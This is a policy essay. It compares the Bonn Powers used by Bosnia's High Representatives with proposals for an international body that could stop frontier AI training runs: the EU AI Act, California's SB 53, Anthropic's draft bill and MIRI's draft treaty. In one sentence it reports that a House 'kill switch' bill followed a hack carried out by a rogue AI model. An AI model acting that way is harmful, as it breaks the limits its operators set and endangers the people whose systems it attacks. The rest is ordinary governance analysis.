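High Representatives also learned to write orders that bypassed officials who would refuse. Bosnia's finance minister, a member of SNSD, missed the 12 September 2025 deadline to fund an early election in Republika Srpska. His deputy released the money a week later, using a power Schmidt had given the deputy in 2022. When the minister held up funds for voting equipment the following winter, Schmidt issued a binding interpretation of his own earlier decision so that the deputy could approve those funds too.

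Anyone who wanted to stop a training run against a government's wishes would look for an equivalent of the toll reserve, something the run needs that someone other than the government already controls.

### The raid on Hercegovačka Banka

In March 2001 the main Croat party, the Croat Democratic Union (HDZ), declared self-rule in the Croat-majority parts of the Federation. It objected to new election rules that weakened its hold on the Federation's upper house. Four days later Petritsch removed the party's leader, Ante Jelavić, from the Presidency. Jelavić carried on, and thousands of Croat soldiers walked out of the Federation's army, apparently expecting the party to pay them.

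Petritsch suspected that the money was passing through Hercegovačka Banka, a bank in Mostar with close ties to the party. On 5 April he appointed an administrator to take it over. This gave her legal control of the bank, but she still needed physical access to it. When investigators went to its branches the next day with Federation police and NATO-led troops, crowds attacked them and injured about twenty soldiers. In the town of Grude, armed men held some of the investigators for hours and made them give back the documents they had collected.

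The troops returned before dawn on 18 April with a much larger force. They sealed off the bank's headquarters in Mostar and broke into the vault, and the administrator got her records. The self-rule movement faded over the following months, and most of the Croat soldiers went back to their barracks.

Petritsch could not have ordered either raid. NATO's commander had to decide that the matter threatened security, and the governments that supplied the soldiers had to accept that some might get hurt. After the first raid failed badly, they could easily have given up. They were willing to go back partly because the outside powers agreed in opposing the HDZ's project. Even Croatia, which had supported Bosnian Croat separatists during the war, had a new government that wanted to join the EU and NATO and refused to back Jelavić, so he had a crowd of supporters in Mostar but no support from a foreign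 state.

### The bargain over voting rules

Lajčák had far less leverage in October 2007, when he imposed rules to stop boycotts of the Council of Ministers. Republika Srpska's leaders saw the rules as a way to outvote Serbs. Nikola Špirić, the state's prime minister, resigned on 1 November, and Dodik, by then prime minister of Republika Srpska again, threatened to withdraw his party's members from all state institutions. If they had left, the state would have had almost no government for the new rules to apply to.

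Lajčák could have dismissed Dodik, as Ashdown had dismissed about sixty politicians and officials in one day in 2004. But the EU force had just shrunk to 2,500 troops. Kosovo was about to declare independence from Serbia, and Western governments did not want another crisis with Serbs at the same time. Russia, which opposed Kosovo's independence, had little enthusiasm for Lajčák's decision either.

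So Lajčák negotiated, and by the end of November party leaders had agreed on matching changes to parliament's rules. In early December he answered the Serb objections about outvoting by issuing an "authentic interpretation", a binding explanation of his own law. The EU initialled its agreement with Bosnia on 4 December, and Špirić soon returned as prime minister.

The imposed law stayed in force, so Lajčák had formally won. But he had needed his opponents' agreement to keep it, and the Bonn Powers were meant to make that agreement unnecessary. Dodik had also learned that threatening to walk out could make a High Representative negotiate. The outcome was not bad for Bosnia, since it got workable rules and a step towards EU membership, and a dismissal might have produced neither.

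### The prosecution of Milorad Dodik

Open defiance became Republika Srpska's official policy in 2021. That July, days before he left office, Inzko made it a crime to deny genocide. Republika Srpska responded with a law, effective in early October, that declared his decision inapplicable on its territory, according to OHR's *60th Report of the High Representative*. Bosnian law had no specific penalty for ignoring the High Representative, so the politicians who passed the Republika Srpska law risked little personally.

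In June 2023 the assembly in Banja Luka went further with two more laws. One stopped the Entity's official gazette, where judges and clerks look up imposed laws, from publishing the High Representative's decisions. The other declared rulings of Bosnia's Constitutional Court inapplicable in Republika Srpska.

Schmidt annulled both laws on 1 July. The same day, he added a new offence to Bosnia's criminal code, under which an official who fails to carry out a High Representative's decision can go to prison for six months to five years. Six days later, Dodik, now president of Republika Srpska, signed the decrees putting the two laws into force, and the gazette published them. State prosecutors charged him and the gazette's acting director, Miloš Lukić, in August. The trial began in February 2024.

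The prosecution was odd because Schmidt had created the offence, and it was in effect an offence against his own authority, which Dodik denied he had. If the judges had accepted that Schmidt was a private German citizen, there would have been no crime. While the case was under way, the ambassadors on the Steering Board called for everyone to respect the independence of the judiciary (*Statement by the Chair of the PIC Steering Board*, reproduced by the Italian Embassy in Sarajevo). They did not ask for a conviction and had no formal part in getting one.

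On 26 February 2025 the state court sentenced Dodik to one year in prison and banned him from office for six years. It acquitted Lukić.

The assembly responded within a day. On 27 February it passed laws that barred Bosnia's state courts, prosecutors and police from operating in Republika Srpska, which covers about half the country. The Constitutional Court suspended the laws on 7 March, partly because it feared that armed officers from the two sides could clash. On 28 March, Republika Srpska's justice minister wrote to judges and prosecutors there. According to Guterres's enclosure, he threatened them with prosecution and the loss of their jobs if they followed the Constitutional Court. Judges there also risked punishment by the state government if they ignored the court.

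State prosecutors also opened a new investigation into whether the laws amounted to an attack on the constitutional order. Dodik ignored their summons. On 12 March they issued arrest warrants for him and two other senior officials (Euronews 2025) and asked the State Investigation and Protection Agency, Bosnia's national police force, to help. Daily Sabah reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the request, though it was unclear whether the police were to detain Dodik or only escort him to court.

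Dodik avoided arrest while the warrant was in force. Republika Srpska's own police guarded him, and he travelled to Serbia, Israel and Moscow. In April, state officers tried to arrest him near Sarajevo but left without him after the Entity's police blocked them. OSW (2025), a Polish state research institute, judged that the failure undermined the credibility of Bosnia's law enforcement and created a "dangerous institutional and legal vacuum". In July, Dodik voluntarily went to the court to give a statement, and the judges withdrew the order to detain him.

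The EU force did not try to arrest him either. Its commander had asked for reserves, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Romanian Armed Force's Detachment assigned to EUFOR ALTHEA Intermediate Reserve Force*, and troops from Romania, Italy and the Czech Republic began to arrive on the day prosecutors issued the warrants. Gulf Times' *EU sends more troops to Bosnia and Herzegovina* reported that local media expected about 400 of them to join a force of 1,100. Schmidt credited the reinforcement with helping to keep the dispute political. He may well be right, because neither side's police fired on the other, but nobody wanted a gunfight, so it is hard to tell how much the extra soldiers mattered.

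### How Dodik lost his office

The appeal judges upheld the verdict. Their ruling became final on 12 June 2025, and the court announced it on 1 August. International IDEA (2025), an organisation that supports democratic institutions, reports that the court later converted the prison term into a fine of 36,500 marks (€18,660), or 100 marks for each day of the sentence. The ban from office remained.

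Bosnia's election law ends an official's mandate automatically after a conviction of this kind. On 6 August the Central Election Commission, a state body, recorded that Dodik was no longer president. The Court of BiH (2025) announced on 18 August that it had dismissed his appeal.

On 22 August Republika Srpska's assembly told Dodik to carry on as president, rejected an early election and made it a crime for the Entity's authorities to help the commission organise one. It also called a referendum for 25 October on whether citizens accepted the decisions of "the unelected foreigner Christian Schmidt" and the rulings against Dodik.

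The assembly's resistance lasted about a month. The Constitutional Court suspended its instructions on 10 September, and on 24 September the assembly withdrew them and left each party free to take part in the election. SNSD had reason to compete, because the commission was going to hold a vote on 23 November and a boycott could hand the presidency to the opposition. On 1 October the party nominated Siniša Karan, the Entity's interior minister and one of the eight people the US Treasury had sanctioned in January.

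Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), a briefing by an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes how the United States then stepped in. On 17 October the Treasury lifted sanctions on four of Dodik's associates. The next day the assembly appointed an acting president and repealed several laws it had passed since 2023, including the one on ignoring the Constitutional Court. On 29 October the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Dodik, his family, his allies and their companies. Two days later, American diplomats told the Security Council that the Treasury had done so in response to "significant steps" by the assembly, and acknowledged months of discreet talks beforehand. The referendum did not take place.

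It looks very much like a trade, and one that favored Dodik. The assembly repealed laws that the Constitutional Court had already annulled, and in exchange Dodik regained access to banks and to Washington, which he visited in February 2026. Karan narrowly won the November election, although the commission found widespread fraud and annulled the results at 136 polling stations. Karan won again after a partial rerun in February. Dodik still led the party, and in the days after the rerun he was demanding that the state return powers over the army, border police, intelligence services and taxation to the Entity.

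The settlement calmed the country, and the repeal had some value because officials who do not recognise a court may still follow a law it has annulled. After October 2025, judges in Republika Srpska no longer had a statute of their own requiring them to disregard the court's rulings. But Schmidt had little to do with the settlement. He had issued an order in January 2025 against an earlier set of the assembly's conclusions, and Republika Srpska's officials dismissed it as irrelevant. In the Dodik case he created the criminal offence, but the state court convicted Dodik, the election commission ended his mandate, a deputy minister paid for the election to replace him, and the US government negotiated the repeal.

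### The troop renewal and the report of October 2026

A year later, on 30 October 2026, all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 2834, which renewed the authority of the EU force and of NATO's small remaining presence for twelve months, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force* (2026). The resolution allows both to take "all necessary measures" to defend themselves. The day before the vote, a helicopter crash near Brčko had killed four Italians serving with the EU force.

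Russia and China voted to renew the EUFOR troops' mandate, then again questioned in that day's debate whether the High Representative's office should exist. *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (Glas Slavonije, 2026) reports that they were the only members to do so. In some earlier years, Bosnian politicians had worried that Russia would block the renewal as a favour to Dodik. *Lobiranje nije promijenilo izvještaj OHR-a* (Madžarević, 2026) notes that this time nobody had publicly threatened to block it.

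Crishock did not attend the debate. Federalna's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a danas o BiH* (2026) reported that Russia's foreign ministry had declared in July that the peace agreement makes no provision for an acting High Representative. In his written report, which covers mid-April to mid-October, Crishock found direct challenges to the constitution less pronounced than in early 2025, but he described quieter methods. Members of SNSD and the HDZ had walked out of the upper house of the state parliament, so bills passed by the lower house often stalled. Republika Srpska's authorities kept ignoring the Constitutional Court, especially on state property. They were also setting up legal arrangements that duplicated the state's, which Crishock thought could lead to a "creeping" separation in practice, according to Federalna's *Uoči sjednice Vijeća sigurnosti UN-a* (2026).

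An override works poorly against a walkout. A High Representative can annul a law that bans the state police, but when deputies leave the room, there is no law to annul. He could change the quorum rules, as Lajčák did for the Council of Ministers, but he would probably face the same threat of mass resignation.

The two parties now also share a position on the Bonn Powers. On 13 July Dodik and Dragan Čović, the HDZ's leader, agreed that Bosnia should annul every decision a High Representative had imposed. Schmitz and Kennedy (2026), two American supporters of Dodik, welcomed this in *Bosnia and Herzegovina* and urged Crishock to declare the powers void from the start. They cite Mato Tadić, a former president of the Constitutional Court, who counted 341 imposed laws. Annulling them all would throw out much that Bosnians use every day, and would also wipe out the offence Dodik was convicted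 of.

When the Steering Board appointed Crishock, it announced that he would take "all necessary measures" within his mandate if anyone challenged earlier decisions. But the board's members could not agree on his successor, and the American ambassador told the Security Council in October that the United States supported his efforts to have local leaders gradually take on more responsibility. A politician in Banja Luka could reasonably doubt that the whole board would support a new dismissal or imposed law.

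### Paper powers and the states behind them

Agreement among the outside states fits the record of obedience and defiance much better than the texts behind the Bonn Powers do. Those texts have hardly changed since June 1998, so they cannot explain why Croat nationalists gave way within months in 2001 while Republika Srpska's leaders held out for years after 2021. In 2001 the outside states were united enough to send soldiers back to a bank where a crowd had beaten them once. In 2007 they wanted calm more than they wanted Lajčák's rules in their original form. By 2023 Russia had left the Steering Board and was encouraging Dodik's view that Schmidt held no office. In 2025 Guterres added a note to his covering letter that some Security Council members did not acknowledge the High Representative. Dodik's assembly finally repealed its laws in a deal with Washington, which told the Council that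 it was "no longer pursuing nation-building".

Schmidt announced his departure as a personal decision, but Glas Slavonije reported that he resigned under pressure from the Trump administration. In its April 2026 report to the Security Council, Republika Srpska's government claimed that the United States had stopped supporting government by imposed decision, according to its news agency, SRNA. The claim overstates the American position, but it shows that the Entity's leaders were watching Washington.

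Other things changed over the same period, and three or four episodes are too few to separate their effects. The troops had mostly gone by 2012, largely because NATO countries needed them in Iraq and Afghanistan, and this would have weakened the High Representative even if the Steering Board had never disagreed. The EU's promise of membership also became less credible. Even in the early years, agreement on the Board did not guarantee obedience. Poplašen refused to accept his dismissal in 1999, when some 30,000 foreign troops were in the country.

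Dodik's removal is the hardest case to fit this explanation. He lost the presidency in August 2025, when the outside powers were badly divided, and no foreign soldier took part. The High Representative's formal powers did matter here. To convict Dodik, the judges needed the article that Schmidt had added to the criminal code. They also needed the court itself, which was created by a law Petritsch had imposed in 2000, when foreign troops and governments still firmly backed him. Obedience in those years left Bosnia with institutions that could later enforce a decision on their own.

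The state institutions' reach was limited, however. The court and the election commission could end Dodik's mandate because the commission, not Republika Srpska, certifies who holds the office. But to bring him in for questioning, prosecutors needed officers who could get past the Entity's police, and they waited almost four months until he came in voluntarily.

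## Who can stop a frontier training run today, and who proposes to give that power to an international body?

No government appears to require a licence for a training run. In the United States, the European Union and China, a developer with enough chips and electricity can start a run of any size without government permission. Existing law mostly applies later, when the developer may have to notify a regulator, publish a safety plan, report accidents or pass an assessment before offering the model to the public.

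An international AI body would therefore have few formal licences to void, and would usually have to impose a prohibition instead. Several groups have proposed treaties that would create such a prohibition. Under the most detailed proposal, inspectors from the United States and China would decide on each training run.

### Notices, audits and recalls

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in giving a regulator power over frontier models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, and the European Commission can designate smaller models that are just as capable. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their largest runs well in advance, so the notice may arrive during training, but the developer does not have to wait for a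 reply.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Article 93 of the Act allows it to tell a developer to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gives this job to the Commission alone, so a national government cannot protect a company by approving of its model. However, the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would have trouble stopping anyone from training a dangerous model, even in Europe.

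The United States has no federal law on frontier training. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law contains no procedure for approving or halting a run.

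Members of Congress introduced several AI bills in 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, would require independent audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would license the auditors, but apparently not the training runs. Another House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors unveiled it after a rogue AI model carried out a hack, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

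Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Semafor gave only one measure a chance before 2027, a Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats".

A leaked draft AI safety bill from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would give the US government a narrow power to stop a model. Under the draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

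Even then, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, as Hashim explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

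Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against the development of frontier models.

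A court hearing protects developers from arbitrary orders, and the politicians whom High Representatives dismissed had no similar protection. But the government could rarely meet a standard of imminent danger while a training run was still going on, because nobody can measure what a model is capable of until it exists.

Anthropic's published position is stronger than its draft bill. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have the legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some of what the company would like to see in law, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). After safety advocates protested, the company promised to revise the part that overrides state laws. Both the policy and the draft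 bill concern the release and use of models more than their training.

China's rules also focus on services for the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures include some rules on training data, but they exempt developers who do not offer the service to the public in China. Officials would hardly need a licensing law to stop a training run, since they have many informal ways to put pressure on a company. They can also encourage a run informally, and an international body would then have no published decision to overrule.

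### Anthropic's figures and the trouble with FLOP

Many of these rules use training compute to decide which models matter, but recent figures from Anthropic make this look less reliable. On 4 December 2026, the company disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. These included some models that advanced the frontier, and some used considerably less compute than the 10²⁶ figure.

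Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that a rule based only on a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold could miss quite capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently, so the recommendation is not obviously self-serving.

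The June proposal (Anthropic, 2026) also has a financial test. It would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This spares universities and small companies. The test would suit an international body less well, because a secret government project might have no revenue and an unpublished budget.

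*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. If a capable model needs fewer operations, a developer can train it on a smaller cluster, which inspectors are more likely to miss. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so the largest may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most people still could not train a frontier model, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would keep a thousand leading chips busy for almost four months.

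AI companies have started to discuss another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

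In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the suggestion on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss curve, but he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. An inspector could at least read the loss during a run, but under Pachocki's plan each company would apply the limits to itself.

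Proposals for an international body still measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), mainly because officials who license a run need a measure that is available before it starts. A developer can estimate the number of operations in advance, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, believes that AI much more intelligent than people could cause human extinction. In November 2025 four of its staff published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building such AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes who would approve a training run, who would inspect it and what would happen to a state that refused to comply. Scher and colleagues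 concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. The authors count 50 to 100 models trained above that level by mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. Developers could keep using their existing models, but any further training run on them could use at most 10²³ FLOP. The approval system would apply only to runs much smaller than those of today's leading companies. Frontier runs would be illegal, with exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

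Inspectors cannot count operations from outside a building, so the draft controls chips as well. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place or on one network would have to keep the chips at a declared and monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above that limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

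The authors also want to restrict research on more efficient training methods and chips. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Anthropic's disclosure supports their concern about algorithms. But a ban on improving algorithms would affect thousands of researchers, and the draft provides for interviewing some of them and checking where they work.

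### Who could start a run, and who could stop it

The treaty would create two bodies. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would set policy. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General, whom the council would appoint for four years and could recall.

The host government would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP to the technical body before it started, along with the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, at the site. They would check that it used only techniques on an approved list, and either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. The article on training does not require them to give reasons for refusing. A Chinese or American inspector could therefore block a run in France that France's own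 regulator had approved.

Once a run has begun, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States and China could apparently each lift a pause on their own runs, though France could not lift one on a French run. Each of the two leading powers could keep the other's runs from starting, but could not count on stopping one that its own inspectors had approved.

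If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could act alone to change the FLOP thresholds immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, whereas Westendorp's citizenship law had no such expiry date.

Countries outside the council would give up their say over the treaty's terms as well as over individual training runs. Amendments take effect once the council's members agree on them, so the United States and China could lower the thresholds for everyone, or add new obligations, without ratification by the treaty's other members.

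For a country like France, the inspectors' power would come very close to an override. It falls slightly short in law because the draft relies on promises between governments. Each member undertakes to prohibit training runs above the limit and to halt any it discovers, but the article on training does not directly void a national licence. A government that ignored an inspector's refusal would break the treaty, though the company might not be breaking any domestic law. The inspectors would have a full override in a country that required their approval under its own licensing rules.

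### How a dispute would end

A member that suspects another of cheating would first notify that government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaining state could then ask the Executive Council to help settle the matter or to approve a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the council approved one, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. These deadlines are very short for diplomacy, but a cluster of ten thousand H100s could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in little more than a day.

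The council decides by consensus. If it finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. The United States and China could use these powers against any other country whenever they agreed. But each could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself, so the procedure would work worst in a dispute between the two most important countries.

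Even if the council is deadlocked, a state can use force. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may respond with cyber-attacks, seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres, without the council's permission. Unless the matter is urgent, it should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its reasons and state when it would stop. The other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards but again needs consensus, so a council member could veto criticism of its own attack.

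A definition early in the draft makes force easier to justify by counting unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. A government that allowed a forbidden run to design new medicines, without first getting an exception, could face an air strike that the treaty permits.

Under the draft, a member that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Countries that have left or never joined are still subject to Protective Actions. The draft leaves out an option that was considered, in which the United States and China would install kill switches in each other's clusters.

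They argue that open provisions on force strengthen deterrence and allow the treaty to limit how states use it. This is a fair point, since governments have attacked nuclear sites without any such rules. But the attacking state would judge its own evidence, at least until the attack was over.

The authors also expect that states could disable data centres without much collateral damage, but the fighting in the Gulf in June 2026 gives reason to doubt this. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) reports that after strikes on large data centres there, outages spread to banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. MIRI's draft would keep AI chips apart from other computers where possible, which should reduce this kind of damage.

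### Milder schemes and earlier ideas

Stauffacher, in a paper published in July 2026 by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, asks much less of governments. The paper divides AI governance into three layers. In the first, a small set of binding rules would cover extreme risks that cross borders, such as loss of control over advanced AI or its use to make biological weapons. In the second, states and developers would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as safety tests and incident reports. Governments would keep full control of everything else.

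The model is banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system and continued to regulate other banks as they liked.

The binding rules would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also showed capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Going by Anthropic's disclosure, this would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026. Stauffacher anticipated the problem and wants the UN's scientific panel on AI to review the threshold regularly. The capability test is harder to fix because a model can demonstrate its capabilities only after some training. Officials could use the test to restrict a finished model, but not to decide whether a run may start.

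The paper leaves decision-making procedures to negotiators. It proposes no voting rule, no penalty for defiance and no body to rule on individual runs. A government's decision to allow a run would stand unless the eventual treaty provided otherwise.

Stauffacher is more concerned with why states would join. He notes that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take part in none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. He thinks they will accept binding limits only if they get access to computing power and open models in return. MIRI's draft relies more on pressure, since it would deny large clusters to countries that don't join. Pressure might work on a country that has to import its chips, but it gives that country little reason to regard the rules as fair.

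In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or individual training runs. It would check whether each government's regulation met international standards. Other states could then refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries specialised chips. A government could still license whatever it wanted, so the scheme would penalise national decisions but not replace them.

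The same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban such development everywhere else. No government could then license a frontier run. The proposal explicitly does not address the rules needed to enforce the ban or whether states would accept it.

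*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Governments would first license AI development at home and limit how much compute developers may use. A treaty would then create an international commission to oversee common limits. An advantage of this order is that the commission would supervise national regulators already in place, whereas MIRI's inspectors would often arrive in countries with no licensing authority.

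| Proposal | Who decides | What happens to a national permission | What follows defiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | US and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve; the Executive Council, by consensus | The state must not allow the run without approval | Sanctions, loss of chips, possibly military strikes |
| Stauffacher | Left to negotiators | It stands, unless the treaty provides otherwise | Left to negotiators |
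| Jurisdictional certification | An international organisation that certifies countries | It stands | Loss of certification and trade restrictions |
| MAGIC | A consortium of member states | No state may permit a frontier run outside the consortium | The authors leave this open |

Few designers have explained how an international body would vote. The Institute for Law & AI's review of their proposals lists the choice between consensus and a simple majority as an open question. The voting rule largely determines whom the body can overrule. A body that needs consensus can't overrule any of its members, but if a simple majority is enough, the United States or China could lose a vote on its own most important companies, and would probably refuse to join for that reason. MIRI's draft avoids the choice by giving a veto only to those two countries.

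### What governments have agreed so far

No government has accepted anything close to these powers. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel are still advisory, though Stauffacher would like the Dialogue to negotiate the binding rules. In July 2026, ICT4Peace and three other organisations launched a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in Geneva. None of the four is a government, and the compact does not give anyone authority over a training run.

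In the best-known commitment on AI between the United States and China, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It concerns one use of AI and does not limit training. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, mainly to promote development and coordinate rules. No published agreement allows either country to inspect or stop a training run in the other.

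A treaty may be especially hard to get from Washington. The Institute for Law & AI observed that American policy was moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements, which would not be enough for MIRI's plan or Stauffacher's binding rules. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with smaller steps, such as setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials and sharing the locations of large data centres. Governments could take both steps without giving up any authority over training, and any future inspectors would need to know the locations.

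## What would the Bonn Powers look like if applied to training runs?

An AI treaty could copy the Bonn Powers fairly closely. The director of the international AI body could suspend a national licence as an interim measure, impose a rule on a country whose legislature had not passed one, and remove a regulator or a company officer. High Representatives worked out the details of their powers as they used them. A frontier training run can be over in five months, so an AI treaty would have to settle the details before the first dispute.

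### Suspending a licence

The Bonn text allows interim measures when the parties cannot agree. With AI, the parties would be the director and the national regulator. Disagreement alone would be a poor trigger, because the director could create it by objecting. A treaty could instead list grounds for interim measures, such as a developer switching to an undeclared training method, or a test showing that a partly trained model has an ability on an agreed list of dangerous ones.

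The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors find out. On request, a government would have to hand over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The technical body would also approve in advance a set of small changes to the training procedure, so any other change would stand out.

The director would order the developer to save a checkpoint, stop training and leave the saved copy where it is. The order would also suspend the developer's licence, so a developer who carried on would be breaking national law. This works only if each member state's law already makes the director's orders binding on companies. The developer's own engineers would carry out the order, and the national regulator would check that they had.

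Under the Bonn formula, an interim measure lasts until domestic authorities replace it with a decision consistent with the peace agreement. A director who also interpreted the AI treaty could reject every replacement and keep a run suspended indefinitely. A fixed limit is safer, such as the thirty days that Scher and colleagues allow for emergency changes to their thresholds. The director would have to reach a final decision within that limit, because otherwise a government could wait out the suspension and let the developer resume from the checkpoint.

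The powers that the Peace Implementation Council listed at Bonn include scheduling meetings. A director with the same power could schedule a hearing, so a ministry could not delay the case by never agreeing to a date.

### Imposing a missing rule

The director would impose a law when a country missed the deadline for passing its own. Bosnia's parliament had five days after the Bonn conference, though the drafts were already months old. A country with large AI data centres but no law on training would need longer, perhaps six months. After that, the director would publish a short law in the country's official gazette, and the country's courts would apply it like any other.

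The law's contents should depend on who has to administer it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes three stages in which companies first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval. A director could impose the first stage without much help, because the company files the notice and an official only has to receive it. Approval requires staff who can judge a safety case, and a reluctant government would be slow to hire them.

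The director could instead prohibit all runs above a certain size until the country has a working regulator. This would be harsh on developers, but it would give parliament a strong reason to pass its own law. Bosnia's politicians would have had less reason to wait for the High Representative to impose laws if those laws had been worse for them than any they might have agreed on themselves.

An imposed law should also be narrow. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* explains that the American aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design separately from the manufacture of copies. Similarly, the director's law could cover only training and leave the sale and use of finished models to the country concerned.

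The director's law would lapse once parliament passed its own version, which it could amend freely as long as the result met the treaty's minimum. Westendorp allowed no amendments to his citizenship law. Any FLOP limit in the director's law should expire sooner, perhaps after two years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then after two years a run just under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed about 9×10²⁶ FLOP when the director imposed the law.

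### A Steering Board for AI

A faithful copy of the Steering Board would choose and fund the director. It would meet monthly, as the governments planned at Bonn, or four or five times during a five-month training run. The board could cut the director's budget or publicly disown a suspension, but could not annul it. To stop a run that the director wanted to leave alone, the board would have to find a new director.

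The United States and China would be unlikely to accept a director they could not overrule. Scher and colleagues give each council member a veto, but this makes the director too easy to overrule, because a member would be most tempted to use its veto when the order concerned its own company.

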